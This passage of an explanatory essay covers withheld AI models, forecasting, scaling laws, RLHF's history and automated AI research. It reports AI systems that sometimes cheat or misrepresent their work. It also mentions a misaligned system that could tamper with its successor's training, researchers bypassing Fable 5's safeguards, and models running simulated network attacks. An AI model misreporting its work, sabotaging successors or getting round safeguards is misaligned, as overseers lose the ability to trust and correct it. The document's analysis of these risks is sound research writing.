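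Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch both models off. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had not exposed an ability unique to Fable 5. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In September Anthropic released improved versions of both models but still limited the unrestricted one to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

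Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company attack, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In October Moonshot AI introduced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

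Kimi K3.1 Pro remained very capable, whatever Moonshot removed. AISI called it the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how attacks on well-protected companies would go. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

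Stamos was therefore close on timing, although his prediction was about finding flaws and AISI tested whole attacks. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and cites a start-up's claim that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, open-weight models were closer to catching up at finding flaws than Stamos thought. Anthropic's forecast runs until June 2027. OpenAI and Moonshot AI have already reached the level it described, but the forecast was that "many" companies would.

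### Time gained and time used

How much time withholding gained depends on who wanted the capability. A criminal who could work with a closed model had GPT-5.5 within three weeks of the Mythos announcement, though OpenAI could monitor requests and close the account. A criminal who needed a private copy that nobody could monitor waited about seven months. Meta's approval process delayed a criminal who needed a private copy by a week.

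GPT-2 is harder to judge because withholding the model encouraged people to copy it. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that others could reproduce it. If OpenAI had released everything in February, nobody would have needed to reproduce the model, and if OpenAI had kept it entirely secret, a copy might have taken longer than six months. Instead, OpenAI announced an impressive result and explained how to get it, but withheld the model. A developer that wants to delay others would do better to say less about its methods, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the danger is real.

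OpenAI spent the months it withheld its model mostly learning about the problem. This was worthwhile, but it gave newspapers and social media companies no reliable defence against machine-written text. Anthropic's partners strengthened real software, but open-source projects had far too little time. About two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, roughly nine in ten of the flaws reported to those projects still had no known fix.

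Withholding also kept the model from many defenders. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Those left out could use weaker models, which were often good enough to find flaws. In October, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access so that more security teams could use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

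Nobody knows how many of the flaws defenders would have found anyway. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending as well as a new model. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the money would require testing an older model with the same budget on the same code, and nobody has published such a test.

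It is even harder to count the attacks that withholding prevented. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 went on general sale without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the worst fears, but OpenAI's model had safeguards and was probably weaker at building attacks than the model Anthropic withheld. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a better test because its developer can't control how people use it. Researchers could compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had repaired with attacks on similar software that nobody had checked. They would have to allow for Anthropic having chosen the partners whose software mattered most, since attackers have the most reason to target that software.

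## How well researchers foresee where their work leads

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared fake news, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared cyberattacks. Both companies acted on forecasts, as anyone who wants to control a discovery must. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought he had found a logical limit to such forecasts.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

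1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism depends on such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". For example, anyone who could have described the transformer exactly in 2010 would have invented it then. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about growing food.

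Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but logic can't show how much of it there will be. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep changing history, but it bases this on past evidence, not proof. That seems right, though it makes little difference to a researcher deciding what to publish. More usefully, the article mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one, which shows that people can sometimes foresee what an invention will do long before anyone knows how it will work.

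Popper did not rule out all prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. He also distinguished laws from trends. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so it can't support a firm prediction, though he agreed that trends are worth watching.

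Researchers can still forecast rates and broad effects. A developer can't know which idea will make training cheaper next year, but if training efficiency has tripled every year for a decade and many teams are still looking for improvements, it can reasonably plan for another tripling. It can also expect more competitors to be able to afford today's capabilities. Both forecasts assume a continued supply of money, chips and researchers.

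### What scaling laws predict

The most precise forecasts in AI come from scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and training compute to its average error on text. In Popper's terms they are trends rather than laws, because researchers have measured them but don't agree on why they hold.

The error, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, *p*, and the loss is the average of −ln *p* for the words that actually come next. The value of −ln *p* is 0.69 for a word the model gave a 50% chance and 2.3 for a word it gave a 10% chance.

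A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes this curve as holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the loss that training can still remove, a thousandfold increase leaves 0.9³, or about 73%, of that loss. A developer can measure the curve on models trained with little compute and use it to estimate the loss of a model that needs much more, before training it.

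But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so researchers can learn little from it about any one ability. If only 100 words in a million depend on multiplication, a model that learns it perfectly might cut its loss on those words from 5 to 0, yet its average loss would fall by only 0.0005. The same would be true of a rare but dangerous skill.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights and about five times as much training compute to make the same jump, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task.

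Experts misjudged some of these jumps even after seeing test results. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, without making that change in design, and it did better than chance.

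In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence might be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found that abrupt jumps in all-or-nothing scores could disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

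| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left-hand column rise steadily, but someone who measured only completed tasks would see almost no improvement until the model was fairly good, and then a sharp rise.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of the tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss improved even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because abilities also appeared suddenly on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a different counterexample, a retrieval puzzle that a transformer can't solve at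 all unless it has enough layers.

A jump in a model's score that comes from the choice of metric can still mean a jump in danger, because a hacker gains little from an attack that fails at the last step. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, a model that succeeded at each step with 90% probability would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98%, it would succeed about half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues' point is useful because it gives evaluators a reason to measure the individual steps, which could warn them before any model completes the attack.

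But finer measures do not make every ability predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the irregularity may come from poor methods. One task that seemed to have no trend showed one when they looked at models with a wider range of losses.

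*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they learned from the same mix of data, even when their designs differ. Developers often change the mix, and when they do, they can't rely on the old relationship between loss and abilities.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A method from November 2026 does much better at predicting abilities that small models seem to lack. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of the solution to each problem and measured how their scores rose as the hints grew. In simplified form, their equation is:

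accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

Here *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the size of the hint, *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because compute and hints add inside the brackets, a hint of a given size raises the score as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If seeing half the solution helped as much as 100 times more compute, a small model's score with that hint would forecast the score of a model trained with 100 times more compute and given no hint.

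They tested this on a family of models and a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored near zero until they had used about 10²² calculations in training. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, the researchers predicted how a model trained with 10²³ would score without hints. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and harder tests, using hints cut the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

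The largest model in the main test was trained with only about a third of GPT-3's compute, so the method is still unproven on frontier models. If it works there, safety teams could estimate how much compute a model needs to acquire a known dangerous skill. But they first have to think of the skill, write a test for it and usually supply worked solutions, so Popper's limit still applies to skills nobody has thought to test.

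### The record of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, starting with his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
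| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

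Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both sets of problems, but had not expected FrontierMath scores above 90% until about 2030. The researchers' forecast for mathematics, from a December 2024 survey, was wrong by about 28 years. They had published at leading AI conferences, but their expertise in how AI works did not make them good at predicting when it would succeed.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise more steadily than they did. Suppose a score has doubled from 3% to 6% in six months. A forecaster who expects three more points every six months predicts 15% after another year and a half, while one who expects the score to keep doubling predicts 48%. Doubling is often the better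 guess at low scores, though it has to stop before 100%.

The misses in the table are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they have a common cause. AI stayed on the faster trend, so nearly every forecast that assumed a slowdown was wrong. If the trend had broken, the same people would have looked too optimistic. The trend could still break, or it could speed up again, as OpenAI's training results did in 2026.

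Some forecasts did predict progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which failed. They include Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site tracks the "loudest" predictions, which favours bold ones. Todd also found company leaders slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. That still makes them better guides than superforecasters over this period, but outsiders may find it hard to rely on them because they also profit when people believe their products will soon be powerful.

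Forecasts of particular dangers matter more for control than forecasts of general progress. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so someone who had extended the trend since early 2025 would have expected such a model in about November 2026, not April. That seven-month gap was as long as the time Anthropic gained over open-weight models by keeping its own restricted. The trend mostly covered skill at turning known flaws into attacks. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart, so forecasters had no good trend to extend for that skill.

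AI may make forecasting better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A researcher deciding whether to release a model needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if they release it and what will happen if they don't. These forecasts are hard to score because the researcher can observe the outcome of only one choice.

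### From safety research to ChatGPT

One AI technique had consequences that its developers still disagree about. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(*s*ᴮ − *s*ᴬ)), where *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance.
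3. The training algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to make AI safer. Nobody can write down everything people want from a machine, but people can often recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano thought researchers should get this simple method working before trying harder problems, such as training a system whose work people can't judge. Many AI researchers at the time thought that learning from costly human judgements was impractical. Christiano was right that it could work, but he later judged his timetable for applying it to language models about 2.5 times too optimistic.

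OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than any consumer application before it. *Emergence* (2025) says that ChatGPT surprised AI researchers as well as the public, because it could do things that some people had thought were a decade away.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research, and critics replied in the comments. One argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. The critic also recalled having warned for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling chatbots, so the argument was not only hindsight.

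Christiano thought the chat window, the free access and a stronger underlying model contributed more to ChatGPT's success than RLHF did. In his view, most people had not noticed how good language models had become, and some other product would soon have shown them. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations. He also argued that if nobody had developed RLHF for safety, John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built it or something equally good.

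Christiano and the critic agreed more closely on the numbers than on the cause. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought each dollar of the added money did more harm than an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

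The evidence on RLHF's own contribution is mixed. Christiano cited comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than a similar one trained on written examples and highly rated answers. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially useless. Sydney would be a good test if Microsoft had built it without RLHF, but the critic was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

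Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and that otherwise they are to blame for the race. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects of its own. That is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If developing RLHF early gave safety researchers an extra year of experience with it, it may also have given companies a year's head start on chatbots.

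The people who built RLHF foresaw that it would make models more useful, but not how much a free chat window would change public interest and investment. Their training gave them little reason to expect this, because an engineer can fully understand the method without knowing how consumers, investors and rival companies will react.

### Whether rough foresight is enough

Researchers have often predicted the right kind of danger but the wrong date. Wiener warned in 1960 that fast machines might finish their work before people understood it. Joy expected knowledge alone to let small groups do enormous harm. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone had split uranium. Some argue that people who know what is coming can prepare for it without knowing when.

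Some preparations are worth making whatever the date of the danger, such as ensuring that hospitals can replace vulnerable software. But they take time, and a wrong forecast can leave them unfinished when the danger arrives. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace their software, and they wait a year to start because experts expect serious attacks in 36 months. If the attacks come after 20 months instead, the hospitals will be exposed for 16 months. Had they started at once, they would have been exposed for four. Starting early costs money sooner, and some of it will be wasted if the danger never arrives. But forecasts over 18 months were mostly too slow, so starting too early is safer than starting too late.

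Dates matter even more for measures that cause continuing losses. A company that withholds a model loses sales every month, and a government that caps training runs gives up benefits until it lifts the cap. Neither can keep its measure in place indefinitely because of a warning that something bad will happen eventually.

Researchers' record of predicting dangers is also less impressive than the famous examples make it look. People remember Wiener and Szilard because they turned out to be right, and nobody has compiled a full list of the dangers researchers have predicted, including those that never came. Nine months after OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be misused, it had seen no strong evidence that anyone had done so. Vague warnings are also more likely to come true than precise ones, but they are less useful to the people who have to prepare.

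A warning can fail because people listened to it, so counting failed warnings is also an unreliable measure of researchers' foresight. McDonough makes this point about Marx, whose account of capitalism's faults showed capitalists what to change to prevent a revolution. If software companies fix their products before attackers get a model like Mythos Preview, the predicted wave of attacks may never come, and the people who predicted it will appear to have been wrong.

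## What changes when AI systems do the research

A forecast that extends a past trend assumes that research will go on much as before. AI companies are trying to change that by having AI systems do the research, which would also change who controls a discovery. A human researcher can publish an idea, keep quiet about it or take it to a competitor. An AI system's ideas are produced on its owner's servers, and the owner can put every copy of the system to work on the next idea. The company gains power over its staff, because their refusal to work matters less if AI can do their jobs. But it may lose control of the research if the staff don't understand what the system has found or don't have time to check it.

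### How much of the research AI already does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading companies have disclosed. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. AI systems wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

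The second figure matters more for control. When AI writes every line of a program, a person can still decide what the program should do and review the result, but by August a quarter of the work was being done without anyone following it closely. However, Anthropic defines and measures both figures itself, and that quarter may have been the easiest part of the work to hand over.

Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done.

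AI systems still fail at some research that people can do. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. One automated system generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, but workshops can be less strict than main conferences. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI-written papers.

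### The feedback loop

Automated research could speed itself up in four steps:

1. A developer puts its best AI system to work on AI research.
2. The system finds better algorithms, data or code, so that the same chips achieve more.
3. The developer uses these improvements to build a better system or to run more copies of the old one.
4. This larger or more skilled workforce starts on the next improvement.

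The loop can continue without new chip factories, which take years to build. If it compressed years of advances into months or less, the result would be what Chan and colleagues call an "intelligence explosion".

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to do the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The company can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and AI systems produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take up to a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all its compute for research.

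However, researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. The returns to research effort, called *r*, measure whether the growing workforce can keep up with this rising difficulty.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the software has just become twice as good, so the same chips now do the work of twice as many researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. If twice as many researchers finish a given job in half the time, the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. When *r* is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. When *r* is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. When *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster, so progress speeds up.

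| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work compared with the previous doubling | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 8 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |
| Third | 16 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Fourth | 32 months | 4 months | 1.4 months |
| Total | 60 months | 16 months | 10.2 months |

If the last column continued forever, the software would double infinitely many times in under 14 months. This is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much better AI could become before then.

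### The estimate of a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean that progress accelerates. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1.

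The full model separates two effects. One number, λ, measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and another, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, λ/β, is *r*. With *A* for the quality of the software, the model gives:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would reach that speed in about 17 months.

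The result is sensitive to *r*. With the same λ, the tenfold speed-up would take about 11 months if *r* were 1.9 and 27 months if it were 1.2. These times are counted from the point when AI does all the research, and they assume that *r* stays constant while the software becomes several hundred times better. Models of this kind have a track record only for growth of a few percent a year.

The estimates of *r* may be too high, because compute grew rapidly in the years they cover and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. They may also be too low, because most leave out the large improvements made after pre-training. They are good enough to show that acceleration is possible, but far too rough to predict when it might happen.

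### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which *r* measures. The others are a shortage of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time.

Compute may be the most serious constraint, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplied labour by ten and compute stayed the same, progress would be only 3.5 times as fast. If the estimates of *r* include gains that came from extra chips rather than from researchers, the same formula could reduce the average *r* from about 1.4 to 0.8, and progress would gradually slow.

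The evidence on compute is mixed. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones well, but some methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. He concludes that such methods weaken the loop, but probably only slightly.

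Data could also run short. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public methods and public data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made compute 12 times as effective, while better methods made it 3.7 times as effective. If these results hold for large models, developers would struggle to maintain the pace of progress once they had used most of the internet's data. But Patel and Han think data may matter less for large models, and automated researchers could be good at testing which data help.

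Even a few tasks that AI can't do could limit how much it speeds up research. If AI made nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about nine times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

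A large training run can take three months or more. A developer that had to train every new model from scratch could make only about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers thought. It could move faster by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, or by finding ways to train with less compute, but nobody has shown how much either would help.

### Why thinking faster is not enough

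Most sciences rely on experiment as well as reasoning. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple simulation to study how much intelligence can speed up discovery. At each step, an agent picks the best available idea with probability *b* and otherwise picks one at random. It then tests the idea, which takes the same time for every agent. If almost all ideas are dead ends, an agent with *b* = 0.9 makes progress about nine times as fast as one with *b* = 0.1. If most ideas work, the advantage nearly disappears.

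Slow tests held back even a perfect agent, which needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission for some steps also reduced the more intelligent agent's advantage, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when tests were quick. That agent wasted little time elsewhere, so the permission requirement added proportionally more to its total time.

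The limit comes partly from how Luuk built the simulation. A more intelligent scientist might design an experiment that settles ten questions at once, which the simulated agents can't do. Still, the argument is a good reason to expect drugs and materials to arrive more slowly than ideas for them. It gives much less reason to expect delays in AI research, where many experiments are programs that finish in minutes or hours. Luuk acknowledges that these limits are weaker in digital fields.

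### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR examined this question at Anthropic, with access to confidential information. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

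Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on how AI is changing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The secrecy helps Anthropic keep control of its ideas, but it also makes it harder for the public to know how quickly control over AI research is passing to AI.

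Others explain the speed-up differently. According to Tadepalli, METR credited AI with 80% of it, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips reduces AI's share to under half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's progress may have done the same a year later, for the same reason. If so, its pace should level off as OpenAI's did, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep raising it.

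Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the assessment as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Progress sped up even though training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without faster growth in compute. But progress could still hit a limit at several times today's pace.

Later in November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR analysed 13 of these models, which OpenAI had tested on a sample of its own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, compared with about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

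If the measurements are right, OpenAI's pre-training suddenly started to improve much faster, but the measurements can't show whether AI caused this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and used the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. This explanation fits the timing well, but to test it, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model took and who or what found each improvement.

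The measurements may also mislead. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though he doubts that it is. A larger problem is that pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about later training while publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

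Broader measures of capability have not improved as suddenly as OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not capture. For now, the loss data are strong evidence of fast progress in one part of training, but only weak evidence of a feedback loop.

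### Proofs that people can check but not grasp

Mathematicians already have to deal with discoveries that nobody fully understands. In November 2026 Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take 16 years.

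Nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is correct. It is written in Lean, a language in which every step is code, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from the rules. People can run that program on their own computers and read the final statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure that Lean has checked the theorem they care about and that the proof assumes nothing improper. After that, they can safely use the theorem in other work.

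They may still not know why it is true. Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a stand-in for the understanding mathematicians really want, and that the companies' race for solutions harms the field.

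A correct proof does not answer the medallists' complaint, which was not about whether AI's proofs are correct. One reply is that people can study a proof after a computer has checked it, and AI may help to explain it. This works if people have time to understand the proof before AI builds many more results on it.

Researchers' control of a discovery also depends on how well they understand it. Suppose an AI system finds a fast way to split very large numbers into their prime factors, which would break some widely used encryption. Anyone could check each answer by multiplying the factors, so the danger would be obvious at once. But if nobody understood the method, researchers couldn't tell which other kinds of encryption it threatened or how to design a safe replacement.

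AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean that could certify the resulting model as safe, because nobody can define harm precisely enough.

### Who checks the automated researchers

Chan and colleagues warn that if AI does most of the research, people could lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also tamper with its successor's training so that the successor is misaligned too.

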